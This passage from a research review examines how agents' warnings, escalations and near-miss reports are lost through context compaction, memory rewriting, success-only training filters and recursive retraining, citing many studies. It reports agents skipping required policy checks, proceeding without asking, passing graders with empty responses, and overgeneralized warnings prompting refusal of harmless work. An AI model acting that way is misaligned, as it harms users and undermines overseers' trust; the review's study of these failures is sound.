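These results are the closest to warnings. "Don't touch the payment system" and "I stopped because this password also opens the payment system" protect against the same hazard, and neither is needed to finish replacing passwords. But the first comes from a user and the second from the agent, and nobody has measured how often compaction drops the second. An objection that the team has already overruled might be dropped even more often, since the task can go on without it.

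In Wang and colleagues' remedy, a small model reads each user message and copies any instruction into a separate list, which the harness adds to every summary. Retention rose above 90% in all three kinds of record. But the small model reads only what the user writes, so it would not copy a near-miss report or an objection that the agent wrote.

A developer who trains on the steps after compaction teaches the successor to carry on as if nobody had raised the warning, even if the full transcript still contains it. If the harness saves only what the model received after compaction, the developer may never see the warning.

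### Turning runs into lessons

Agents can also carry experience from one run to the next as short written lessons, which take less computation to reread than full traces. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, which IBM uses in its products. The researchers tested it on AppWorld, a simulated set of applications for tasks such as email, payments and shopping.

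After each practice run, a model writes one to three lessons about what to do differently. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote 290 lessons from 147 runs, 228 from successes and 62 from failures. The system then groups similar lessons and merges them only if following one would amount to following the other. Each resulting guideline has a count of the lessons behind it, called its support.

This reduced the 290 lessons to 191 guidelines. Of these, 144 came from a single lesson each, and the other 47 absorbed the remaining 146 lessons. An earlier version of the system had instead asked the model for a small set of highly relevant rules and received twelve, which Jayaram and colleagues say read well. They compared the results on 168 new tasks:

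| Guidelines given to the agent | Tasks completed | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | – |
| 12 compressed rules | 82.7% | 2.9 |
| 47 guidelines with support of two or more | 85.7% | 5.9 |
| All 191 guidelines | 89.3% | 9.5 |

Jayaram and colleagues attribute the gap between 2.9 and 9.5 to the lessons that occurred only once, which a summarizer drops because they look unimportant. The intermediate result supports a weaker version of that claim. Adding the 144 single lessons to the 47 repeated ones gained 3.6 points, or about six tasks, and the researchers treat differences below about five tasks as noise. The other 3 points of the gap are the difference between the twelve compressed rules and the 47 repeated lessons.

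A second experiment, with a different agent system and the model GLM-5.3-Flash, strengthens their case. Using 29 guidelines with high support barely raised task completion, from 87.8% without memory to 88.4%, while using the full set of 164 raised it to 93.2%. Each of the fifty warnings in the running example would have a support of one, so a short summary would leave them out.

At least one model, the weaker gpt-oss-120b, did better with a selection of its guidelines than with all of them. It completed 39.9% of tasks without memory, 51.2% with all 199 guidelines, and 55.4% with a selection of about 29. The selection always included guidelines with high support and added a few from tasks similar to the current one. A warning derived only once would therefore reach the agent only if the current task resembled the one that produced it, so the agent could miss a stored warning when the same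 hazard reappeared in an unfamiliar setting.

Selection also requires a record of where each guideline came from. Jayaram and colleagues found that one version of their software rebuilt each merged guideline from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped everything else, including the support count. Another error counted some lessons twice. They now test that merging leaves the total support unchanged. A developer looking for warnings would need such information even more, because without the source run nobody can check what nearly went wrong or whether the faulty script is still in use.

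A guideline could have high support and still be wrong. Under one such guideline, the agent was supposed to keep requesting pages of results until a page had fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the application returned five items at a time, so the agent stopped after the first page and missed the rest. After the researchers rewrote the guideline by hand, completion of the hardest tasks rose from 66.7% to 73.0%. Their system could not detect wrong or outdated guidelines. Ranking warnings by support would have the same problem, and would also put a correct warning about a rare hazard at the bottom.

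The IBM study covers procedural lessons and scores them by how many tasks the agent finishes. A warning that prevents one serious loss in thousands of runs might add nothing to that score. The system also labels each lesson by whether its run succeeded, so a lesson from a near miss that ended well would be labeled as coming from a success.

### Doubts that become facts

A warning's meaning can change when a record is condensed, even if the warning is kept. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, studied mem0 and LangMem, two products that use a language model to turn conversations into stored facts. Kwon gave each product five phrasings of a casual remark that a user named Alice had been promoted to administrator. Both products stored the remark every time as a confident statement that she was an administrator. A simpler store kept each message word for word.

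Kwon then tested how an agent acts on such statements. The agent controlled access to a system, and Alice's true access level was lower than the one recorded in its memory. When the memory stated flatly that she was an administrator, five models wrongly granted 81% of the test requests. When it said "Alice is probably an admin", two models granted none and the other three granted between 24% and 40%. But "reportedly" had no effect in four of the five, which again granted 81%. Naming a source made little difference, and a forged reference to an official system worked as well as a plain assertion.

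The problem also occurred when nobody lied. In some test conversations, Alice had been an administrator but lost the role in a later session that the memory product never received. The agent then wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. It granted none when the correction appeared in the same conversation.

Labels did not reliably solve this. An "unverified" tag next to a confident statement had little or no effect on some models. When explicitly told to distrust the memory, the agent escalated every decision, even when the memory was correct. Asking the memory model to preserve the speaker's doubts worked better, cutting wrong grants from 45% to 10%. Kwon built all of these scenarios, so the percentages don't indicate how often such errors happen in ordinary use.

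The experiments concern qualified claims about access, and what they imply for warnings depends on whether the qualifier expressed doubt that something was safe or doubt that it was harmful. "The old database is probably unused" gives an agent a reason to check before deleting it, which is lost if the claim is recorded as "the old database is unused". A tentative warning such as "this script may damage the backup" could instead become "this script damages the backup", which preserves the warning but might lead an agent to refuse a harmless job.

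### What repeated rewriting does

Many memory systems revise their notes after every run, and each revision can introduce errors. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewriting notes does damage even when the experience behind them is sound. They chose 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved every time without notes, gave it the correct solutions, and had it update its notes after each puzzle over several rounds. With those notes, its accuracy on the same puzzles fell to 54%. When it wrote notes from the whole set at once, its accuracy stayed at 100%.

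In a longer series of puzzles, the researchers varied what the model could do at each update. Accuracy was 43.2% when the model could rewrite old notes, 50.0% when it could only add new ones, 70.0% when it added notes without seeing the old ones, and 76.6% when the system kept only the raw records. Rewriting therefore caused part of the drop in accuracy, and mistakes in old notes influenced new ones even when the model couldn't edit the old notes.

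This also happened with stronger models. GPT-5.5, working as a coding agent with full control of its own memory, scored 78% without notes, peaked at 80% with them, and fell to 68% after 400 steps.

One cause Zhang and colleagues identify is that a model generalizing a lesson can drop the conditions under which it applies. This matters especially for warnings. The note "wait for the backup to finish before migrating the database" might become "wait for backups before making changes". An agent following the broader version would delay harmless work, and a developer who saw the delays might delete the note. The study used puzzles, household simulations, shopping and similar tasks, so applying this cause to warnings is an inference.

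Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, offer a mathematical reason to expect losses. They treat a summary as a message with a limited budget of B bits, and ask how often someone using it must get an answer wrong. Their lower bound is

P(error) ≥ (H − B − 1) / log₂ M

where M is the number of possible answers and H is the uncertainty about the right one, in bits, before anyone reads the summary. This is an instance of rate-distortion theory, which studies how much error a given amount of compression forces.

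Suppose each of the fifty warnings in the running example identifies one faulty setting out of 1,024 equally likely ones. Specifying each setting takes 10 bits, so all fifty take 500. A 200-bit summary can supply an average of only 4 bits per warning. The average error rate in identifying the settings from the summary must therefore be at least (10 − 4 − 1) / 10, or 50%, however well the summary is written.

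But real summaries are much larger than 200 bits. A page or two could easily list fifty settings, so the bound seldom forces a model to lose them. Wang and colleagues' separate list is further evidence of this, since adding a few lines recovered most of the lost instructions. In practice, warnings disappear mainly because the model uses the space for other content.

The argument is stronger when each summary replaces the one before, because once the original is gone, a later summary cannot restore what an earlier one dropped. If each summary kept 90% of the warnings in the previous one, about 17 of the fifty would remain after ten rounds (50 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 17.4). Colaco and Lahjouji predict something worse, that errors will grow faster than linearly with the number of summaries.

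In one test, a small model read a document containing twelve facts and periodically summarized its notes. At the end, it recalled between 33% and 56% of the facts, and it recalled the fewest when it summarized most often. A version that could look up the original passages recalled about 95%. The gap supports the claim that irreversible summaries lose more information, but the test is too small to establish how the losses grow.

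The loss appears to follow a different curve in Salle and colleagues' programming task. Based on their averages, about 69% of the rules remained after the first summary, 36% after the tenth and 12% after the thirtieth. If every summary had removed as large a share as the first, fewer than 3% would have remained after ten. Most of the loss came in the early summaries, perhaps because a rule that a model restated once was likely to be restated again. The later averages rest on fewer runs and may reflect a different mix of models, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain. A developer who saved only the summaries would still lose nearly a third of the rules at the first step, and would lose most of the rest by training on the last summary instead of the first.

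## What selecting successful runs does to warnings

A warning that survives condensing is still lost if the developer discards the run it belongs to. Developers routinely discard a large share of their agents' runs because a model trained on failed attempts learns to repeat the mistakes in them.

The standard method is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which has four steps:

1. An agent attempts a large number of tasks, often several times each.
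2. A program or another model scores how each attempt ended.
3. The developer keeps the attempts that passed and discards the others.
4. The developer fine-tunes a model on the attempts that remain.

*Marathoner* (2026), which trains agents for very long tasks, gives a recent example. The model Kimi K3 attempted about 53,000 tasks in each of three harnesses. The researchers trained a smaller model on the 40,820 runs whose results passed every automatic test. If each harness ran every task once, the researchers discarded about three quarters of the runs. Slinko and colleagues report a similar loss, about 61%, for SWE-smith, a collection of software-repair runs.

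### When stopping counts as failing

Suppose a developer runs the earlier password-replacement task ten times, with one of the passwords also unlocking the payment system. In eight runs, the agent stops and asks the engineer on duty. In the other two, it changes the password without asking, and by luck the payment system keeps working. If the test checks only that the old password no longer works, the two careless runs pass and the eight careful ones fail. The successor is then trained only on the passing runs, so its data for this task contains only examples of going ahead without asking.

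Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, use the term "compliance bias" for the incentive to proceed without justification. They trace it partly to how benchmarks score agents. One benchmark compares the final database with a correct copy, so an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number scores the same as one that checked. In another, an agent that uses extra turns to check its work may reach the step limit and score nothing. They also cite a finding that graders of web agents give zero both to an agent that declines to act and to one that leaks a user's credit card number. A developer who filtered runs with such a grader would discard both.

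However, graders don't always treat stopping as failure. *MM-tau-p²* (2026) describes a telephone-support test in which the agent correctly found that a customer's SIM card was locked and passed the case to a human because it could not unlock the card itself. The judge marked this a success in one evaluation and a failure in another. Harder tasks are more likely to need a human, so the inconsistency affects them most. A filter based on this judge would keep some escalations and discard others more or less arbitrarily.

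Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian report that an agent giving empty responses scored 38% on τ-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers under written company rules. If a request should be refused, the correct final database may be the unchanged one, so an agent that does nothing can pass.

Developers can also count a handoff to a human as a proper ending. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes training data for customer-support agents built from real conversations. Its filter kept only runs that ended in a recognized final action, including a clarification request or a handoff. Of the 8,178 runs that remained, 10.28% ended in a clarification request and 4.16%, or about 340, in a handoff. The filter would still remove a run in which the agent raised a concern and then ran out of steps before reaching a final action.

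### Near misses that pass

A near miss usually passes the filter because the task ended well. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz et al., 2026) measured how often this happens on an airline version of τ-bench. In one example, a customer asks to cancel a reservation and says it was made that morning. The airline allows such cancellations within 24 hours of booking. The agent cancels without looking up the booking date, and the run passes because the customer happened to be telling the truth.

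The IBM researchers detect these cases by converting each company rule into code. For every action that changes the database, the code shows which information the agent needed first. A second program then searches earlier in the trace for a lookup that supplied it. If there was none and the final database is correct anyway, the run counts as a near miss. Across six models, 8% to 17% of the runs that changed the database were near misses.

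Other tests give higher figures, partly because they check for more kinds of violation. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) also counted misstated policies and invented details as violations, and found violations in 27% to 78% of successful runs, depending on the model and type of task. A language model made these judgments, but the researchers checked all 131 airline cases by hand and agreed with about 94% of them. *PolicyGuide* (2026) tested two systems built to make agents follow company rules, and 34.7% to 47.3% of the database changes in successful retail runs still lacked a required check.

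Newer models have the same problem. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 models on 47 simulated cases of helping a patient get care, with rules about consent and evidence. The agents achieved every required outcome in 921 runs, but broke at least one rule in 254 of them (28%). In 164 of those 254, the agent lacked a necessary permission, most often the patient's consent. Claude Opus 5 achieved the outcomes in 81.6% of its runs and Grok 4.6 in 66.0%, but each followed all the rules in only 52.5%. A developer who judged only by outcomes would choose Opus 5 to generate training data, and more than a third of the successful runs they kept would break a rule.

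These studies count risky shortcuts rather than warnings. An agent that never noticed the missing check would not have reported it, so keeping its run loses no warning, but it does give the successor an example of skipping the check.

When the agent does notice the wrong setting, as in the case of the expired access that saved the customer database, reporting it has no effect on the score. An otherwise identical run passes with or without a careful account of the problem at the end, so the filter keeps these reports as often as any other text in a successful run.

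Developers may then shorten the runs they keep, which puts the report at more risk. *EvoCUA* (2026), on agents that operate computers, trains only on successful runs and uses a judge model to exclude redundant steps from training. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) includes a prompt instructing a model to delete rounds from research agents' runs without changing the correctness of the final answer. Typical candidates for deletion include abandoned attempts and extra checks of facts already established. A similar prompt applied to an operations agent could delete a second check of a database address, or a separate note about what nearly happened, and keep the commands that finished the job. The prompt exempts a failed step if it led the agent to change its approach, so the agent's failed deletion might survive without the explanation.

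### What repeated selection does

A filter's effect on warnings depends on its relative retention, w, which is the chance that it keeps a run containing a warning divided by the chance that it keeps an ordinary run. If it keeps 20% of runs with warnings and 40% of ordinary runs, w is 0.5.

Suppose a share p of all runs contain warnings. The odds of a warning are p / (1 − p), the number of runs with warnings for each run without one. Filtering multiplies those odds by w. If the successor then produces warnings at the same rate as its training data, and the developer filters its runs in the same way, the odds are multiplied by w again. After t rounds,

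odds after t rounds = wᵗ × initial odds

In the running example, 50 of the 10,000 traces contain a warning, so the initial odds are 50 / 9,950, or about 0.005. If w is 0.5, five rounds divide the odds by 32, leaving an expected 1.6 warnings in every 10,000 new traces. The table gives the expected number for other values of w.

| Relative retention w | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
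|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 1.6 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 45 | 30 | 17 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1.5 | 75 | 368 | 2,247 |
| 2 | 100 | 1,385 | 8,373 |

These are averages, and chance can eliminate the last few warnings sooner, even without selection. The formula also holds only if each generation trains solely on its predecessor's filtered runs, but real projects often mix runs from different rounds. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) kept 221 of 1,320 runs in its first round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning. For the second, it generated new runs with the retrained model, pooled them with the old ones, and kept 291 of the combined 2,640.

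A single value of w can be misleading because filters treat different types of warnings differently. Suppose 20 of the 50 warnings are escalations that left the task unfinished, and the other 30 are near-miss reports and objections in runs that succeeded. If the filter removes every escalation and treats the other 30 like ordinary runs, the average w in the first round is 0.6. After five rounds, about 30 warnings would remain, none of them escalations, because the number of warnings falls only in the first round. Applying the average of 0.6 to all five rounds would instead predict about four remaining warnings. A developer who counted only the total could miss that one type of warning had disappeared.

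No published study appears to have measured w for warning records, so the table shows what follows from a given value and does not predict what will happen to a real agent. The scoring examples suggest that w may be near 0 for escalations where the test requires a finished task, and near 1 for reports in successful runs.

When w is above 1, selection makes warnings more common. This can happen if the score rewards stopping at the right time. *AgentAbstain* (2026) is a benchmark of paired tasks. The agent should act in one task, while a small change in the other means it should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent that always acts or always refuses passes only one task in each pair. The benchmark measures agents, but a developer could use the same kind of score to filter training data. If an agent completed 40% of the tasks that called for action and stopped correctly in 80% of those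 that called for stopping, w would be 2.

The table's last row would then have warnings in 84% of traces after ten rounds, and the agent would be useless. A paired score works against this because an agent that stops on harmless tasks fails them, and the filter discards those runs. The score must also recognize justified stops. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose that whenever an agent pauses, the system should record which condition was unmet, what the agent did about it and how the matter ended. They designed these records for auditing, but a filter could use them to distinguish useful escalations from runs where the agent simply gave up.

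### Judging runs against a narrow reference

Some filters select runs that resemble good examples the developer already has, rather than runs that succeeded. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) study what happens when those examples cover only part of the range that matters. Their motivating case is a hospital or bank that cannot pool its data with others and so checks generated data against its own records.

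Their mathematical model represents each generation as a multivariate Gaussian (a bell curve in several dimensions) with a mean and a variance. Each generation's model produces candidates, and the selector keeps a fixed fraction with the highest scores. The score peaks at a target point u*, which represents the local idea of a good example. The developer adds the selected items to the data from all earlier generations and fits the next model to all of it. The proof assumes that the score is concave near the target and that the process starts and stays close enough to the target.

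Without selection, accumulating data in this way keeps the variance from collapsing. With selection, Qiao and colleagues prove that the mean moves to u* and the variance shrinks to zero. The rate follows a power law:

total variance after t rounds = O(t^(−ψ))

Here ψ is a positive number that depends on how strongly selection narrows the data, and O means that the variance is at most some constant times t^(−ψ). If ψ is 0.5, for example, this upper limit falls to a tenth of its first-round value by round 100. The limit keeps falling, but much more slowly than if it halved each round, because the old data dilute each new selection.

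A single bell curve has no separate clusters, so the theorem concerns loss of spread and does not directly show that a rare group disappears. Simulations outside the proof's assumptions come closer to showing this. One used several clusters of unequal size, with 300 items per round. After 200 rounds, accumulating data without selection had preserved all of the original spread, accumulating with selection had preserved 14%, and replacing the old data with selection had preserved essentially none. In the Gaussian simulations, generating more data per round slowed the collapse under replacement without selection but hardly helped when selection was used.

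The researchers also trained image generators for several rounds. When the selector's reference contained only airplanes, the variety of the generated images fell quickly. In another test, they divided real images unevenly among ten parties and measured recall, the share of real images that fell within the range of the generated ones. After ten rounds on CIFAR-10, a collection of images in ten classes, recall was 0.48 when images were picked at random and 0.35 when the selector picked those closest to the centre of a party's own images. On pictures of faces, the local reference did better than random picking, with a recall of 0.46 against 0.28. Qiao and colleagues suggest that faces are so alike in structure that even a biased sample captures their basic features. A narrow reference therefore does most harm when the missing material is very different from what the reference contains.

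Their remedy is a shared reference that the parties build without exchanging raw data. In one version, every party contributes to each candidate's score, with diminishing returns for adding more items that the same party favors. The other version computes a kind of average of the parties' distributions and selects items that bring the generated data closer to it. Recall on CIFAR-10 rose to 0.58 with the first version and 0.57 with the second. The researchers warn that if most parties share a bias, or someone corrupts the shared reference, the selection will impose that bias on everyone.

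Qiao and colleagues did not test agent traces, so applying their result to warnings is an inference. Suppose an operations team selects its agent's traces by how closely they resemble the team's normal work, which is mostly routine updates. A trace in which the agent stops over a shared password looks unusual, so the selector may wrongly score it as a poor run. Keeping all the old traces would slow the loss of warnings, but each new batch would still favour routine work. Also comparing traces with examples from the security and database teams might help identify the shared password as a known hazard, but it would help less with a hazard that no team had encountered.

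### Selecting steps instead of runs

Discarding whole runs also wastes material that developers want. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work through a command line, notes that keeping only successful traces can remove the interactions that teach a model to diagnose problems and adapt. Some developers therefore judge runs on more than their outcome. In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), a reviewer reads each complete run and is told that final success or failure is not enough to determine its training value.

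Slinko and colleagues select individual steps. A language model acting as critic labels each step in a failed run as good, unnecessary or harmful. Each step's contribution to the training objective is multiplied by a weight of 0 or 1. Harmful steps have a weight of 0, so the new model still reads them but is not trained to reproduce them. It can therefore learn how an agent recovered from a mistake without learning to make it.

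The test of step selection used 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed runs on software repairs. A model trained on all the runs solved 28.5% of the test problems, one trained only on the successful runs solved 30.9%, and one trained with step selection solved 32.2%. The gain over discarding failed runs was small but statistically significant.

Whether the model would train on an escalation depends on the critic. Its instructions are to imagine the shortest correct path to a solution and label a step harmful if it moves away from that path. A question to the engineer on duty is rarely part of the shortest path to a finished repair. The model would still train on the question if the critic called it unnecessary, but not if the critic called it harmful, because Slinko and colleagues exclude only harmful steps.

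The critic labelled only 7.1% of the steps in failed runs as harmful, so an escalation would probably be more likely to be kept than under a filter that discards the whole run. But the critic's labels were not very reliable. They matched human labels on 58.6% of 444 steps, and about 40% of the steps the critic labelled harmful were not harmful according to the human labels. The reported results do not separate out escalations.

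The method does less about risky shortcuts that happened to work. Slinko and colleagues gave every step in a successful run full weight, including the 4.1% that the critic rated harmful. When they excluded those steps too, the model solved 29.4% of problems instead of 32.2%. A developer who cared only about that score would have reason to keep those steps.

*Iris* (2026), which trains search agents, also keeps badly judged turns as context while excluding them from the training objective. But it first discards runs below a minimum number of tool calls, to remove tasks that a simple lookup could solve. If the same rule were applied to an operations agent, it would discard a run in which the agent spotted a hazard early and stopped, and no judge would have looked at its steps.

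Excluding a warning from the training objective while leaving it in the context could also teach the new model to disregard warnings. Suppose an agent objects that nobody has tested the rollback, the critic labels the objection harmful, and the agent then proceeds with the release. The new model would learn to proceed after reading such an objection, though it would not learn to write one.

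## How rare records die out over generations of retraining

Even when a filter favours neither warnings nor ordinary traces and the expected number of warnings stays at 50, the set of warnings can change between generations. Each generation is a new finite sample, so some hazards drop out while others appear two or three times.

### Loss by chance

Suppose a successor produces each kind of trace with a probability equal to its share of the training data, so that only chance can change the frequencies. The company trains it on the 10,000 traces, has it write 10,000 new ones, trains the next model on those alone, and repeats the cycle.

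If a kind of trace makes up a share p of the data, each new trace has a probability of 1 − p of being something else. The chance that N independent traces all miss it is

(1 − p)ᴺ

Each hazard in the running example has a single record, so p is 1/10,000 and N is 10,000, which gives a chance of about 0.37 that the record disappears in one generation. On average, the company would lose the records of about 18 of its fifty hazards in that generation, even with no filter and no mistakes by the model.

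The expected number of records per hazard is still N × p = 1, because hazards with several records make up for those with none. But while a hazard with two records can later fall to one or rise to five, a hazard with none has a p of zero, so no later model in the line can write about it. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) proves that in the simplest case this process is identical to Wright–Fisher drift, the standard model of how small populations permanently lose rare gene variants by chance, even when nothing selects against them.

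For later generations, it helps to use the Poisson approximation. When a rare item has an expected c copies in a large sample, the chance of getting none is close to e⁻ᶜ. Let sₜ be the chance that a hazard with one record has disappeared by generation t. For it to disappear by generation t + 1, every copy in the first new sample must die out within the next t generations. Averaging over the possible numbers of copies gives

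sₜ₊₁ = e^(sₜ − 1), with s₀ = 0

The first five values are 0.37, 0.53, 0.63, 0.69 and 0.73, so about 13 of the 50 hazards are likely to remain after five generations. Since the expected total is still 50 warnings, each surviving hazard has almost four warnings on average.

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) derive the exact solution for Poisson sampling in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*. A hazard that starts with c records is lost only if all c lines die out, so the chance of losing it is sₜ to the power c. The table applies their result to the running example.

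| Records of the hazard at the start | Chance of loss after 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 2 | 14% | 54% | 71% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 21% | 42% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 4% | 18% |
| 50 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0.02% |

In the last row, all fifty warnings concern the same faulty script, and the lesson almost certainly survives ten generations.

Suresh and colleagues find that the time a model takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred at the start. A hazard with ten records has an even chance of lasting about 27 generations. They conclude that relatively frequent words and phrases could survive a great many rounds, but this is no reassurance about a warning with one record. If each model wrote 100,000 traces instead of 10,000, and all of them were used for training, that would help a single-record hazard as much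 as starting with ten records.

Most simple measures would miss the loss. The total number of warnings varies by chance, typically by about 16 in either direction after five generations, so a developer who counted 45 warnings would have no reason to worry. The overall spread of the data would hardly change. For data that follow a bell curve, Suresh and colleagues find that the spread vanishes only after roughly as many generations as there are samples in each generation, or about 10,000 here. A developer would notice that 37 hazards had disappeared only by listing the hazards and checking for each one.

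### How well the calculation fits real models

Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, tested the calculation on trained models. The simplest were trigram models, which predict each word mainly from the previous two. Le trained the first model on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* or Melville's *Moby-Dick*, then trained each new model on 30,000 tokens generated by the one before, continuing for 12 generations. Le counted words outside the 1,000 most frequent as rare.

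Le found that the last training set contained 20% of the original rare words for Darwin and 18% for Melville, the same shares predicted from drift. The prediction used only word counts, with nothing fitted to the results. Across all the trigram runs, it was off by at most three percentage points.

Neural networks lost rare words either faster or more slowly than drift predicted. A small network that wrote one character at a time, trained from scratch in each generation, kept only 4% of its rare words after six generations, because it misspelled most of them in the first generation. OPT-125m, a small language model that Meta had already trained on a large body of text, kept 59% after ten generations, compared with the 33% that drift predicted. Le started each generation of OPT-125m from Meta's original weights, and suggests that those weights supplied words that had disappeared from the data.

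Draws can also fail to be independent. Sampling software generates its random choices from a starting number called a seed. *Break Step* (2026) reports that reusing the same random draws in every generation speeds up the loss of diversity, and that all seven models that lost diversity with repeated draws kept it with independent seeds. Some rapid collapses may therefore result more from the sampling software than from recursive training. A company that ran its agent with the same seeds in each round could lose warnings faster than the table indicates, and could fix this by changing one line of code.

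The calculation also treats a count of zero as permanent, because every new trace comes from the model. In practice, an operations agent also reads alerts and error messages from real systems, so if the faulty setting is still there, a later agent may run into it and write a new warning. But unless the company has kept the old trace and still trains on it, it is relying on luck to avoid harm the second time, as it did the first.

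### The experiment that drew attention to collapse

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on recursive training. It distinguishes early collapse, in which a model loses information about the tails of the data distribution, from late collapse, in which its output has little resemblance to the original data and often much less variety.

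Shumailov and colleagues trace collapse to three kinds of error, which can add up over generations:

- **Statistical approximation error** comes from finite samples. It is the main kind, and the only one in the calculation above.
- **Functional expressivity error** arises when a model cannot represent the data, however much of it there is. Someone who fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks will put the most likely value between the peaks, where there may be no data at all.
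- **Functional approximation error** comes from the training procedure, such as the choice of objective. It would remain even with unlimited data and a model that could represent anything.

They show that statistical error alone must eventually make every sample identical. The probability that a given item is the one that remains equals its initial share of the data. In the running example, a trace about a particular hazard would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking over the whole data set. With samples of that size, reaching this end state would take thousands of generations, so the early loss of single records matters much more in practice.

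Their language-model experiment used OPT-125m and wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They fine-tuned the model on the articles and divided the text into blocks of 64 tokens. For each block, the model wrote the next 64 tokens, which produced an artificial data set as large as the original. They trained the next generation on this artificial text, repeated the process through generation 9, and ran the whole experiment five times.

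The measure was perplexity on real Wikipedia text, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. The original model scored 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after. When later generations received no original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original text, the increase was minor.

In one example, the prompt was a passage about medieval church towers. Generation 0 continued with an inaccurate but recognizable paragraph about architecture, generation 5 listed languages, and generation 9 listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The models lost rare text and increasingly wrote what the original model would have found likely, but they also wrote some sequences that it would never have produced. Penalizing repetition did not help, and it doubled the perplexity.

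This experiment made recursive training a widely discussed problem, but it is weak evidence about how fast an agent would lose warnings. The model had 125 million parameters and was already old in 2024. The models also generated text by beam search, which follows several possible continuations (five here) and keeps the most probable. Beam search avoids unlikely text by design, so the results combine the effect of chance with a strong bias toward typical text.

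### Sampling that favours likely text

Developers often make a model favour its more likely continuations because the results are more fluent. One way is to lower the temperature, a setting that adjusts the probabilities before the model picks a token. At a temperature of 1, the model uses the probabilities it learned. Below 1, it favours likely tokens more strongly, and at 0 it always picks the most likely one. Top-k sampling allows only the k most likely tokens, and nucleus sampling allows only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total, such as 95%.

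Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Tails*, distinguish two ways that rare content is reduced. Top-k and nucleus sampling cut off the tail, and a lower temperature narrows it. A finite sample also cuts the tail, but by chance, so an item just below the cut-off may still appear. They also trained a network to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a task in which large divisors are rare. The network's answers left out part of the tail, and a second network trained on those answers did not learn skills that a network trained on correct answers had mastered.

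A calculation shows how quickly a low temperature can work. Suppose that at a certain point in a job, the agent begins a warning 4% of the time and carries on with the job 96% of the time. The odds of a warning are 1 to 24. Sampling at temperature τ raises those odds to the power 1/τ. If each successor learns the new odds exactly and the developer samples at the same temperature again, then

odds after t rounds = (initial odds)^((1/τ)ᵗ)

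At a temperature of 0.8, the chance of a warning falls from 4% to 1.8% after one round of retraining, 0.7% after two, 0.2% after three and about 0.006% after five. The odds are multiplied by about 0.45 in the first round but by 0.29 in the third, because this temperature reduces the odds by a larger proportion when the warning is rarer. With a filter of constant relative retention, that factor would be the same every round. Nucleus sampling at 95% would remove the warning in the first round, since carrying on with the job accounts for 96% of the probability.

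The effect reverses when a warning is the usual response. If the agent answers a particular alert with a warning 80% of the time, sampling at a temperature of 0.8 raises that to 85%. Low-temperature sampling therefore removes warnings that are unusual for their situation and makes standard ones more common, even if both are equally rare in the archive. This would endanger an objection that an agent raises in one release review out of 25, but not a routine escalation that nearly every copy of the agent makes.

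*Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos, 2025) compared sampling methods on two small language models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2. Each model received the first 256 tokens of a Wikipedia passage and wrote the next 256. The table gives a score for how little the text repeats its own phrases, before recursive training and after nine rounds. Human text scores 88.8.

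| Sampling method | GPT-2, before | GPT-2, after | SmolLM2, before | SmolLM2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned probabilities | 94.9 | 99.8 | 90.8 | 91.6 |
| Nucleus sampling at 95% | 92.3 | 86.7 | 87.4 | 47.4 |
| 50 likeliest tokens | 84.6 | 70.2 | 82.6 | 57.4 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 87.8 | 25.1 | 83.0 | 24.4 |

A temperature only slightly below 1 caused the largest fall in both models. Sampling from the learned probabilities kept SmolLM2's text close to human writing, but GPT-2's text became more varied than human text and hardly resembled it. Its similarity score fell from 90 to 7 out of 100. The score in the table measures repeated phrases within a document, so it does not show which rare topics disappeared.

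Raising the temperature later cannot reliably bring back rare records. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) proves that temperature only redistributes probability among outputs the model can already produce, without changing their order of likelihood. If an agent has become more likely to write a garbled command than a particular warning, a higher temperature makes both more common, but the garbled command remains more likely.

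### When the category survives but its core does not

The calculations so far treat a warning as either present or absent. A category can also keep its share of the data while losing its most characteristic members. Zhang, Du and Luhan measured this with images in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026).

The researchers used small pictures of clothing and accessories from the Fashion-MNIST collection. T-shirts made up 80% of the real images and bags 20%. Each generation of the image generator trained on 128 unlabeled images. In the main comparison, 72 were fresh real images and 56 came from the previous generator. In one version of the experiment, the researchers added random noise to the internal code of each generated image before passing it on. They repeated the process for six rounds.

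A separate classifier then identified which images were bags and gave each a confidence score. The rare core consisted of the bag images that scored at least as high as the median real bag. These made up about 10% of the reference images.

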